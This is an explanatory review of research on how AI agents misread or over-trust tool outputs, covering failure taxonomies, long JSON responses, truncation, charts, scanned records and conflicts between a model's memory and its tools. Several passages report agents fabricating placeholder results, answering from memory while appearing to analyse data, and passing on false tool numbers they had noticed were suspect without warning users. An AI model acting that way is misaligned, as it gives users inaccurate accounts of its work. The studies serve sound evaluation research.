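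The last step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, according to the paper's main text. A figure caption gives 83.5%, combining 70.7% for software and 87.6% for terminal tasks. By either figure, someone who inspected only the last step of each run would miss the problem in more than four out of five failures.

These results exclude 588 runs, or 43% of those that failed, because they had no single decisive mistake to recover from. Another 343 runs succeeded despite a mistake the annotators had marked. The researchers describe their findings on recovery and self-detection as directional because they are based on smaller samples than the classification of mistakes.

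### Breakdowns with no place for misreading

The TRAVERSE codebook at least has a category for misread output. Several benchmarks of data analysis, where misreading ought to be more common, don't.

In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) asked agents 104 questions whose answers were spread across several databases. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 did best, with 57% of its attempts correct. Two of the researchers read 30 failed runs from a dataset of book reviews and defined five failure modes, one of which covers runtime errors. GPT-5 then judged 196 wrong answers, attributing 57% to incorrect implementation, 31% to an incorrect plan, 11% to selecting the wrong data and 1% to not attempting the question.

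The judge had to choose at least one of these modes, and by default exactly one. It was also instructed to base its diagnosis on the tool calls that contributed to the answer. If an agent computed the right table but copied the wrong row into its answer, the judge would probably label the error "incorrect implementation", even though the code was correct.

Many of the 57% are probably real method errors. In one run, the agent's search pattern extracted 1932 from a book's ISBN as the publication year, which was actually 2004. In another, a pattern meant to find "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". But Ma and colleagues also describe an agent that discarded a correct answer. It had received a hint about mismatched identifiers that applied to other questions, concluded that its result must be wrong, and reported a different one. Without the hint, it answered correctly in two of five attempts. Classifying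 this failure as an implementation error leaves out the agent's rejection of a correct result.

The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.4 labelled the same runs, incorrect implementation fell from 57% to 44% and incorrect plans rose from 31% to 42%. A human reviewer's labels matched GPT-5's exactly in 20 of 30 runs. Ma and colleagues say they want to rank the failure modes, not measure exact frequencies, and the ranking held, though only by two points with GPT-5.4. A category as small as TRAVERSE's perception family could easily double or disappear under a different judge.

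Some misreadings never reach this analysis because the benchmark's scoring scripts accept any response that contains the complete correct answer, even if it also contains false statements. For example, an agent that gives the right purchase rates and then draws an unsupported conclusion from them would pass.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CODA-BENCH*, made agents find the relevant data among an average of 980 files before analysing it. They sorted 200 failures by hand into four stages. Code generation accounted for 44.0% of GPT-5.5's failures, data discovery for 33.0% and execution for 6.5%, which leaves 16.5% for "task understanding". For Kimi-K2.6, code generation accounted for 34.7%, data discovery for 40.7%, execution for 12.6% and task understanding for 12.0%.

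"Task understanding" covers misinterpreting either the question or the data, so only some failures with that label can be misreadings. The lower share for Kimi-K2.6 doesn't show that it reads data better, because it failed more often at finding the right files, and an agent that opens the wrong file gets a discovery label however it interprets the contents later. GPT-5.5 in the mini-SWE-agent harness found exactly the right files in 83.0% of tasks but answered only 61.1% correctly. It therefore had the right files and still gave a wrong answer in at least 21.9% of tasks, which leaves room for misreading.

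The breakdown in *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) is more detailed but has a similar gap. The benchmark tests 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on long biological analyses in which later questions build on earlier ones. Opus 5 also served as the judge and, for failed attempts at 150 of the questions, could assign up to five labels from a list of 13, or none if none fit.

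The most common problem was choosing the wrong set of results, usually by submitting far too many or far too few. This made up between 25% and 71% of the labels, depending on the model and harness. Fabrication, meaning synthetic or placeholder output, made up 20% of the labels for Grok 4.3 and at most 7% for any other combination. No label is specifically for misreading the result of an analysis. The closest is "input misinterpretation", which covers misreading the files the agent received, such as confusing one sample with another.

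Shaked and Nagisetty partly overcame the limits of the fixed list by having the judge describe each failure in a sentence and grouping similar descriptions automatically. This produced 12 further failure modes, which covered 42% of the failed attempts. Most of the rest were too unusual to form a group. In one of the 12, the agent computed a list of genes from the data and then added well-known ones from memory that the data didn't support. That is a misreading under the definition used here. It belongs to a family of failures in which the agent used prior knowledge instead of the data, which made up 3% to 15% of the grouped attempts for every combination except Grok 4.3. In half of Grok 4.3's grouped attempts, the agent answered from memory without opening the data.

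The OmicsBench judge was fairly consistent, with a kappa of 0.76 between two passes over the same 100 attempts. But Shaked and Nagisetty did not compare it with human annotators, so it could have made the same mistakes in both passes.

### What a comparable rate would need

The studies that do have a related category give very different figures.

| Study | What it counts | Closest category | Share |
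|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVERSE study | Every mistake in a run | Perception, as a whole family | 1.5% |
| Bandi and colleagues | Failed runs, by main cause | Response misparsing | 7.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed runs, by stage | Task understanding | 16.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Barke and colleagues | Failed runs, by first unrecovered failure | Misinterpretation of tool output | 30.6% |

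The models and tasks differ too, so this table can't show which agents misread most. The choice of denominator alone can produce a similar spread. Suppose 100 agents analyse the checkout experiment. Twenty never get their code to run and ten compute the wrong rates. The other 70 print the correct table, but 14 of them write that it proves the new page raises sales.

Misreading then affects 14% of all runs, 20% of runs with a correct table, and 32% of failures. If each of the 20 agents with broken code tried the same command five times, misreadings would make up only 11% of all mistakes. A grader that checked only for the number 0.118 might find no misreadings.

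The 20% figure is the most informative for most purposes because it excludes agents that never had a correct output to misread. Unlike the share of failures, it also doesn't change when a better model stops crashing. Calculating it requires examining successful runs as well as failed ones, which few failure analyses do.

Studies would also need to specify whether they count runs, root errors or every wrong step. They would have to apply the same rule for what counts as a misreading, and Zhou and colleagues' strict evidence rule would be a good start. They should report agreement for that label alone.

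Controlled experiments come closest to measuring how often models misread tool outputs. In SilentProbe, for example, models misread empty results 41% of the time, a rate with a clear denominator. But Li and colleagues created those situations deliberately, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent would encounter one in ordinary work.

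## Why are long and structured outputs misread?

An agent that asks a hotel-booking service for available rooms may get back 65,000 characters of text when it needs a single price. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models read such responses. The researchers wrote 1,298 questions about real responses from six services, covering hotels, car rentals, flight seats, shoes and company filings. They gave each model the correct response along with the question, so a wrong answer couldn't come from a bad query or a failed call. The models answered from a single prompt instead of running as agents, which makes the test less realistic. But the test does measure the share of attempts in which a model misreads a correct response, which most counts of misreading don't.

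### Three kinds of question

The services return JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A field can hold a list, and each entry in the list can have fields of its own. A very short response about hotels might look like this:

```
{"city": "Leeds",
 "hotels": [
  {"name": "Park House", "parking": true,
   "rooms": [{"type": "single", "price": 70}, {"type": "double", "price": 95}]},
  {"name": "Mill Lodge", "parking": false,
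   "rooms": [{"type": "single", "price": 60}, {"type": "double", "price": 80}]},
  {"name": "The Crown", "parking": true,
   "rooms": [{"type": "single", "price": 85}, {"type": "double", "price": 125}]}
 ]}
```

An extraction question asks for one value, such as the price of a double room at Mill Lodge (80). A filtering question asks for every entry that meets a condition, such as the hotels with parking (Park House and The Crown). An aggregation question requires combining entries, for example to find the average price of a double room (100).

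These are easy with three hotels, but the responses in the study averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters, depending on the service. Kate and colleagues read 50 wrong answers by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B and found that the models often took the right field from the wrong record, such as the floor area of a different type of room. In the hotel list, the same mistake would be answering 60, the price of a single. Similar field names also caused errors. One service gives every room a `name`, a `room_name` and a `name_without_policy`, all with different contents. Nesting caused errors too. One question asked where flight 1406 lands. The flight was the Munich to Helsinki leg of a trip to Stockholm, but the model gave the code for Stockholm, which the record lists as the whole trip's arrival airport.

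To test whether the surrounding material caused the errors, Kate and colleagues cut each response down to the parts needed for the correct answer. The average length fell from 60,968 characters to 5,056, and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. Agents normally read a lot of material they don't need. In the runs examined in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents later used only 27% of the text their tools returned and never referred back to 36% of the outputs.

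### Reading the data or writing code

A model can answer a question about JSON by reading the text, or it can write a program that finds the answer. For the average price of a double room, two lines of Python are enough:

```
prices = [r["price"] for h in data["hotels"] for r in h["rooms"] if r["type"] == "double"]
print(sum(prices) / len(prices))
```

The same two lines of code work for three hotels or 300, and Python does the arithmetic. Kate and colleagues tested both methods. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest when reading the response, at 70.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-480B scored highest when writing code, at 76.5%. When the prompt also included a schema describing the response's fields and their types, gpt-oss-120b reached 83.2% with code.

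Which method worked better depended on the question. The table compares them for two models, both with the schema.

| Question type | GPT-4o: answers that code fixed | GPT-4o: answers that code broke | Claude Sonnet 4: correct by reading | Claude Sonnet 4: correct with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1% | 14% | 95.7% | 78.8% |
| Filtering | 26% | 8% | 44.7% | 64.2% |
| Aggregation | 40% | 2% | 56.5% | 78.4% |

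Reading works well when the model only has to find one value and copy it. To filter or aggregate, it has to check every record, which a loop does reliably. The reason code does worse at extraction is less clear, but the instructions may be partly responsible. They told models to remove non-numeric characters from numbers before converting them to integers, which, if followed literally, turns a price of 112.89 into 11289.

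GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that almost always ran, so their remaining errors came from code that ran but computed the wrong thing. If the model leaves out the condition on room type in the example above, the program averages all six rooms and prints 85.83 without raising an error. This is a method error, but when the JSON is in the prompt it can also be a misreading, since the model could see the field names and nesting when it wrote the code. Writing code removes the need to read every value correctly, but the model still has to understand the structure. Some harnesses now have code-based parsing built in. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), for example, has the model write a short parsing function instead of reading a long response.

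The reading scores are too low for some models because the main measure required a nearly exact match with the correct answer. When gpt-oss-120b answered filtering questions by reading, it scored 0%, which is hard to explain by misreading alone. It may have added text around its answers or reached the limit of 1,000 tokens (about 4,000 characters). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote an average of 1,044 characters on a set of questions whose correct answers averaged six. But even when another language model judged the answers leniently, no model came close to 90%.

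### Length and position

Kate and colleagues also merged records to make responses of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the responses grew, by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large, the steepest decline. The longer responses also contained more records that resembled the right one, so the decline may reflect the number of similar records as well as the length.

In one test with 80,000-token responses, the record containing the answer was placed at eight positions, from the start of the response to the end. Models tended to do better when the record was near the end. Accuracy varied with position by 5% for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral-large. An agent with a strong position bias could give different answers to the same question if a service sorted its hotels by price instead of by name.

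### What newer models get wrong

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Studies from 2026 suggest that long outputs still cause errors, but that newer models are less likely to pick the wrong value from text in their context.

*LOCA-bench* (February 2026) tested agents in increasingly large environments, and accuracy fell quickly as the environments grew. The models' accuracy began to diverge at around 32,000 tokens, and in longer settings the frontier models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also retrieved far more tool output than the open models, so part of their advantage probably came from looking at more of the data.

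Position seems to matter less now, at least in short lists. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) gave five models a description of a software problem and a list of up to 50 files, and asked which file contained the relevant code. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 94.0% of the time when the correct file came first in half of the lists, and 93.8% when it came first in 72% of them. None of the other models changed significantly either. Opus 4.7 did do worse on longer lists. With files in their original order, it scored 97.3% on lists of up to five files and 87.5% on lists of more than 20, possibly because longer lists contain more plausible wrong files. The prompt told the models to ignore the order, and 50 file names are much shorter than 80,000 tokens of JSON, so a bias towards the end of long responses could well persist.

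The most detailed of the newer studies examines reports from PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) asked agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required running a simulation and finding a number in its output. Reports were as long as 846,800 characters. In some runs, the harness pasted up to 100,000 characters of the report into the prompt. In others, it saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents, so the agent could choose which sections to open.

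With the report in the prompt, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answered correctly 94% to 99% of the time when they had seen the correct value. This is much better than the 2025 results, although choosing among four printed options is easier than answering an open question. With the report in a file, the same models did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs. Instead, they mostly relied on a second output file that they had told the simulator to write, which gave the same results with more digits.

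In one run, GPT-5.1 had to find the acidity of a solution. The report gave 2.751, which was one of the options, and the agent's own file contained 2.75065. The agent read its own file and chose 2.750. This was a misreading because it cut off the last digits instead of rounding to 2.751. GPT-5.2 made this mistake in 26 of 35 such cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it in one of 35.

Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued the same run twice. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the prompt and 61.8% with the table of contents instead. Telling agents to round correctly made no consistent difference, but telling them to answer from the report almost eliminated the mistake. Their errors therefore came mainly from the choice of file rather than from the simulations, and poor rounding caused errors only after that choice. The models ran without extra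 reasoning enabled, and enabling it might have changed the result.

### When the output is cut short

A harness can deal with a very long output by cutting it, which loses the rest, or by saving it to a file and showing the agent a preview. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the second method loses nothing but depends on the agent to fetch what it needs. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes a common version, in which the model sees the beginning and end of a long output with a notice between them. If `y` is the output, `|y|` its length and `B` the limit, the model receives

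`view(y) = y` if `|y| ≤ B`, and otherwise `head(y) + notice + tail(y)`

The notice gives the full size and the location of the saved file.

Suppose a harness cuts the hotel list after Mill Lodge. The average price of a double room in the remaining text is 87.50, not 100. The agent can see that the list is incomplete because the brackets never close, so if it reports 87.50 as the average for Leeds, it has misread the output.

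Cutting long outputs biases which data the model sees. In the fault-finding agent built by Sehgal and colleagues, the harness kept the beginning of each long result. JSON from the same tool always lists its fields in the same order, so the cuts kept removing the same fields. Among the shortened results, one list of containers (isolated groups of running programs) reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while a second list further down reached it in only 4.7%. The model therefore rarely saw a fault that appeared only in the second list.

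Missing data doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. When Sehgal and colleagues reintroduced the faulty cut in a controlled test, the agent identified the cause in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the cut. It made up for the missing data by making more tool calls, a median of 68 instead of 53. The faulty program was so active that it showed up in other tables too. On data from a real deployment, where the cause was harder to spot, the agent was right in none of five runs with the cut and in three of six without it.

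How often agents receive truncated output depends on the tools they use. *TurnCost* studied coding agents using two open models. Their median output was 118 to 286 tokens, and the harness truncated 0.92% of outputs. Because the runs were long, though, 367 of the 600 included at least one truncated output. Business tools return more text. In the logs Petrova and colleagues studied, 37% of requests for a project's "epics" (large pieces of planned work) returned more than 8,000 tokens. No agent in those logs asked for the second part of a response that was too long. This is compatible with the finding in *TurnCost* that agents usually narrow their query after a truncation, since a narrower query isn't a request for the next page. Petrova and colleagues had logs from only one piece of software and couldn't confirm their result elsewhere.

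The newest models are much better at noticing that something is missing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* tested agents on requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search displayed one matching reservation and a count of two. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead with the cancellation in more than half of their runs, although most could report the count correctly when asked separately. When the search displayed both reservations, only six went ahead that often. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tested in October 2026, always opened the second record and never cancelled.

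Even these models need a clear warning that other reservations might match. When the result included such a note, they still acted in 3% to 14% of runs. When only the tool's description mentioned the limit, they acted in 38% to 81%. With no warning, they acted about as often as when there really was only one reservation.

Users and researchers may also be unable to see that an output was cut. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that xAI's tool for reading web pages takes in only the first 0.5 MB of a page, without notifying the user. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), an experiment on the effect of a 30,000-byte limit was inconclusive because the logs had kept only the first 2,000 characters of each output, so nobody could tell whether the limit had ever applied.

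### Plots

An agent's code can also draw plots for a model that accepts images. The model has to estimate the plotted values from the heights of bars or the positions of points, whereas printed numbers are exact. The plot's design can mislead it too. If the online shop's agent draws the purchase rates of 0.100 and 0.118 on an axis that starts at 0.095, the bar for the new page is 4.6 times as tall as the other, although the rate is only 1.18 times as high. An agent that reports a huge improvement has misread a correctly labeled chart.

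Agents can misread misleading charts. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks that depended on a chart in a web dashboard. The models completed 77.42% of the tasks with a normal chart and 43.24% with a misleading one. But the agents hadn't made these charts, and an agent that wrote the plotting code would know more about the data and the axis.

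There is less evidence on charts that agents draw themselves. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that many faults in such charts become visible only once the code has produced the image, and that a chart can look right without matching the data. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes an agent that draws charts while exploring a dataset and can retrieve the exact values behind them instead of estimating from the image. This avoids misreading individual values, and any agent that still has its data can do much the same by printing the numbers. Neither paper establishes how often agents misread their own charts.

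### Scanned pages

Much better figures exist for scanned documents, and they show what happens when the text itself is hard to read. Because scanned pages are not code outputs, the figures are little help in estimating how often agents misread a printed table.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury records, some from the 1790s. Each agent had to find the right volume, read the page with a text-recognition service or its own tools, and reply with one exact number. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, with 64.8% of attempts correct, and GPT-5.6 Terra was the least accurate, with 16.7%.

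Misread digits were the most common cause of failure, at 36% of the 1,269 failed attempts. They affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. Usually the agent confused an 8 with a 6 or a 9. In one table from 1945, a balance of $6,679,298,407.45 has a faint 8 that looks like a 6. Sixteen of 30 attempts read it as a 6, and 11 were correct. Subtracting total withdrawals from total receipts on the same page confirms that the digit is an 8.

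Some of these errors came from the text-recognition service, not the agent. Tambi and colleagues count a digit as misread whether the agent got it wrong from the image or copied it unchecked from the service's text. In the second case, the agent correctly read a wrong output, though it could have checked the page. A model assigned the causes, and an independent check agreed with 93% of a sample. The questions also overstate the problem, because the researchers built them around figures that a page's totals could confirm, which favoured faint and hard-to-read numbers. The researchers work for Veris AI, which makes the simulated file store used in the test, and they released the benchmark with the company that makes the text-recognition service.

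Looking at the page image didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash looked at it in nearly all of its attempts on very blurry scans, yet more than half of the answers it gave were misreadings. Repeating the question didn't always help either. In 72 of the 700 agent-question pairs, the agent gave the same wrong number in all three attempts.

One group of failures is closer to misreading code outputs. In seven questions, the figure printed in the record disagrees with the totals in its own table, and the benchmark counts the figure implied by the totals as correct. Agents succeeded in 24% of attempts at these questions, compared with 41% at the others. In 30 failed replies, the agent reported the printed figure even though its own check had pointed to the right answer. Opus 5.5 once wrote down the correct total and then added, "My answer uses the printed figure." That choice is defensible, since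 the Treasury did print the figure, but the agent had evidence that the figure was wrong.

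## When do a model's prior beliefs outweigh the output?

A language model can usually guess at an answer from its training before it runs any code. If the output conflicts with this prior belief, the model's final answer may follow either one. When a tool returns a ready-made answer, models often accept it even if they could have answered correctly without it. But when they have to work the answer out from data, recent agents often give the answer they would have given without the data.

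### When a tool contradicts memory

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) assembled 542 factual questions with short, checkable answers. They first asked each model every question without a tool and required it to give its best guess. They then asked again with a correct tool return, an incorrect return, an error message or no return. With three wordings of the instructions, this makes 542 × 4 × 3 = 6,504 test cases.

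One question asks who played Colonel Potter in the television series M\*A\*S\*H. A model correctly answered Harry Morgan from memory. When the tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, the model gave that answer instead.

The table gives the results for five open models from 2024. The last row comes from a single extra test of a larger model.

| Model | Kept a correct memory when the tool was wrong | Followed a correct tool when memory was wrong | Repeated the tool when both were wrong | Declined to answer after an error message |
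|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 21% | 96% | 85% | 44% |

A model that always repeated the tool would score 100% in the second column of figures and 0% in the first. It would look too deferential on a test that used only false returns and perfect on one that used only true returns. To tell good deference from bad, the tester has to know whether the tool was right and whether the model's own answer was. Varlamov and colleagues know both because they wrote the returns and recorded the model's answers from memory beforehand.

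Deferring to the tool is also sensible for models this weak. With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 162 of the 542 questions (30%) correctly from memory, and a model with that accuracy should usually trust a database over its own answer. Failing to mention the disagreement is harder to justify. Two annotators read 120 responses to incorrect returns, and none of the responses mentioned that the tool contradicted the model's prior belief.

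Attempts to correct the habit mostly made the models distrust tools in general. When told to trust its own knowledge when confident, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept correct answers 32 points more often. But it followed correct tools 9 points less often, and it declined to answer after an error message 54 points less often. Further training worked well for gemma, which kept correct memories 17.0 points more often and also followed correct tools more. The same training made Mistral keep correct memories 41.8 points more often but follow correct tools 27.6 points less often.

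In the workshop paper *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) studied naturally occurring conflicts between a model's memory and its tools. They gave seven models questions from mathematics, science and general knowledge tests, once with memory only and once with tools only, and counted how often the two answers differed. The rate ranged from 14.1% for GPT-4o to 83.2% for a small Llama model tuned by Groq. The reported average is 49.8%, but the seven rates in the paper's table average 39.9%.

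For the Groq model, the tool-based answer was the only correct one on 1.2% of the questions, while the memory-based answer was the only correct one on 38.1%. Calculators and databases are rarely that inaccurate, so the model was probably misusing its tools. Such conflicts can start with a wrong query or faulty code. When GPT-4o tried to resolve its own conflicts between memory and tool answers, it ended up with a wrong answer in 41.7% of cases where only its memory had been right and in 41.9% of cases where only the tool had been right, so it showed no general preference for either.

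Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies: warning the model about misinformation, rephrasing the material as someone's opinion, and retrieving extra documents. GPT-4o's conflict rate went from 14.1% to 13.8% with the warning, 14.7% with the rephrasing, and 11.5% with retrieval. Retrieval worked best for every model and lowered the rate for QwQ, a 2025 reasoning model, from 75.4% to 55.7%. These figures measure only agreement, and a model's two answers can agree and both be wrong.

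### Tools that return false data

An agent that repeats a tool's false number has read the output correctly, but if it had reason to doubt the number, it may still have failed to check it or to warn the user.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether agents would accept false tool output on 300 arithmetic problems, each a single operation such as a multiplication or a logarithm. The agent's code ran normally, but the researchers altered every number in the printed output before the agent saw it. In the milder condition, the altered number ranged from 1% off to double or half the correct value, and half the time its sign was also reversed. Agents reported the false number in 35.5% of runs, averaged over 14 models. On problems the models could solve without a tool, the rate was still 33.5%.

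The models differed widely in how often they gave the false number when they had the tool. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 48.8% of runs, even though it solved 93.1% of the problems unaided. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 8.3% of runs, and Muse Glimmer 30B in 4.9%.

The source of the number also mattered. Six models reported false values in 40.2% of runs when a tool returned them and in 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. Trust in tools is probably part of the reason, but the instructions also told the agents to use the tool, which may have made them less likely to reject its output.

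Many agents detected a problem with the output. When Qwen3-235B, in its reasoning mode, reported a false number, its reasoning mentioned some problem with the output (including rounding or formatting) 96.0% of the time and the correct value 64.2% of the time. Yet across the arithmetic problems and a similar test with web search, only 4.2% of the answers that passed on false content included a warning to the user.

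In the web search test, the researchers rewrote search results to contain a plausible wrong answer, and agents adopted it in 68.0% of cases. Agents resisted more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which is reasonable, since a model's memory of who holds an office may be out of date. But even on a fact that never changes, the first animal to orbit the Earth, several models replaced Laika with Albert II. In a smaller test on 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of cases. On questions they had answered correctly without the tool, the rate was 33% to 40%.

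Larger models are not always better at resisting a tool's output. Yang and colleagues found that they generally were, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite for agents using a graph neural network, a trained program that classifies items partly by their links to other items. Stronger language models adopted the network's output more completely.

### Removing and reversing the evidence

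In all these experiments, the tool's output contains an answer that the model can copy. When the output is a table of measurements, the agent has to infer the answer, which leaves more room for prior knowledge to influence its conclusion.

Zhang and Li tested this in October 2026 by editing the data. One of their questions is which gene marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 (the correct answer) and PAX7. The earlier example of "noticing without acting" came from this question, where the agent, Claude Opus 5.5, called the deleted gene "the only option left".

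Zhang and Li then restored PECAM1 and swapped its values with those of PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 now looked like the endothelial marker. Opus 5.5 still answered PECAM1 in all three of its runs.

Each question in the study has an original dataset and three edited ones. A harmless edit shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames labels. A withdrawal removes the evidence for the correct answer, and a flip makes the data support a different option. Before editing, Zhang and Li chose a statistic for each question that determines its answer. For the question about the endothelial marker, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. They recalculated the statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked.

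During development, one agent discovered a swap because an old file name remained inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li then passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such traces.

### Why one run isn't enough

Zhang and Li call an answer "evidence-grounded" if it changes when the evidence changes and stays the same when it doesn't. They prove that no evaluator can establish this from a single run on the original data.

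As before, a run on data `E` produces a trajectory `τ` and an answer `a`. The proposition is that for any such pair `(τ, a)`, there are two possible agents that both produce it on `E` but respond differently to some edit of `E`.

The proof constructs two agents that take the same actions, see the same outputs and give the same answer whenever the data are `E`. When the data are flipped, one agent switches to the newly supported answer and the other keeps the old one. A grader who sees only the run on `E` has identical information about both agents and has to give them the same score, even though only one of them follows the evidence.

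This rules out certainty, but the record of a single run can still be informative. If an agent writes that it chose an answer from memory, a reader has good reason to believe that the data did not determine it. If the agent writes no such thing, it is riskier to conclude that the data did determine the answer. On the original hamstring data, Opus 5.5 worked like a careful analyst, and nothing in that run showed that it would give the same answer without the gene.

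### Evidence-grounded accuracy

The measure that Zhang and Li propose combines three runs of the same agent on the same question:

`EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c*  and  (a(T_B E) ≠ a(E) or flag(T_B E))  and  a(T_C E) = c′ ]`

Here `a(E)` is the agent's answer on the original data and `c*` is the correct answer. `T_B E` is the data with the evidence withdrawn, and `flag` means the agent explicitly states that the data do not support an answer. `T_C E` is the data with the evidence reversed, and `c′` is the answer the reversed data support. To count, an agent must answer correctly on the original data, react when the evidence is withdrawn, and follow the evidence when it is reversed.

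Suppose a shop's sales file covers ice cream, gloves, scarves and hot-water bottles, and the question is which of the four sells mainly in summer. The withdrawal deletes the ice cream sales. The flip swaps the figures for ice cream and gloves. Ten sets of runs might turn out like this:

| Sets of runs | Original file | Ice cream deleted | Ice cream and gloves swapped | Counts towards EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
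| 4 | Ice cream | "The file can't settle this" | Gloves | Yes |
| 2 | Ice cream | Ice cream | Gloves | No |
| 3 | Ice cream | Ice cream | Ice cream | No |
| 1 | Scarves | Scarves | Gloves | No |

Ordinary accuracy is 9 out of 10, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 4 out of 10. In the second row, the agent reads the swapped file correctly, but when ice cream is missing, it may rule out three winter products. In the third row, the agent gives the same answer whatever the file contains, which suggests it relies on what it already knows about ice cream.

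The formula gives an agent credit for reacting if it switches from ice cream to scarves after the deletion, even though nothing in the file supports scarves. Zhang and Li therefore also report a strict version, which requires the agent to state that the data are insufficient.

### Results on 18 biology questions

The questions come from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. Zhang and Li found that 22 of its 193 discovery questions could be answered with a single statistic computed from the supplied data. They dropped four because the data didn't support the benchmark's answer, leaving 18.

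| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed the flip | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni, running Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude models in the first rows averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, so the data added only 12 points. Their average evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Chance variation doesn't explain the gap, because answers after a harmless edit matched the originals 98% of the time, the same rate as two runs on unchanged data.

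With the evidence removed, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They stated in only 35% of these runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence was flipped, they followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%.

Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, but this does not show that weaker models are better scientists. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but did not report that evidence was missing. On the strict measure, every agent fell to between 17% and 28%, and with only six agents, the reversed ranking is not statistically significant.

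### Hiding the gene names

An agent might fail to follow a flip because it can't analyse the data or because it already "knows" the answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten of the tasks and replaced every gene name in the files and questions with a meaningless code. The measurements stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recall what each gene does.

For the Claude models, accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed, from 94% to 91%. The share of runs that followed a flip rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra changed in the same way. The agents were clearly able to do the analysis, so their knowledge of the genes must have been a large part of why they had not followed its results.

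One result from the main experiment fits this explanation less well. Agents followed 62% of flips when their answer without data had been correct and 57% when it had been wrong. If prior knowledge competes with the data, they should follow fewer flips on questions they can answer without data. Zhang and Li consider the experiment with hidden names the more direct test, which is fair because it changes the prior knowledge without changing the data.

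Hiding the names helped less after a withdrawal. The agents still received 52% of the credit, compared with 79% when the names were visible. They checked the three genes that remained, found that none fitted and chose the missing one.

Four synthetic problems from GeneBench-Pro, a statistical genetics benchmark, show what happens when a model can recall little that helps. They concern the strength of contacts between distant stretches of DNA, the location of a gene that influences a trait, the effect of a genetic variant on gene activity, and natural selection. Because the researchers generated the data, they know the true values and can flip them exactly, for instance by swapping patients and controls so that a difference changes sign.

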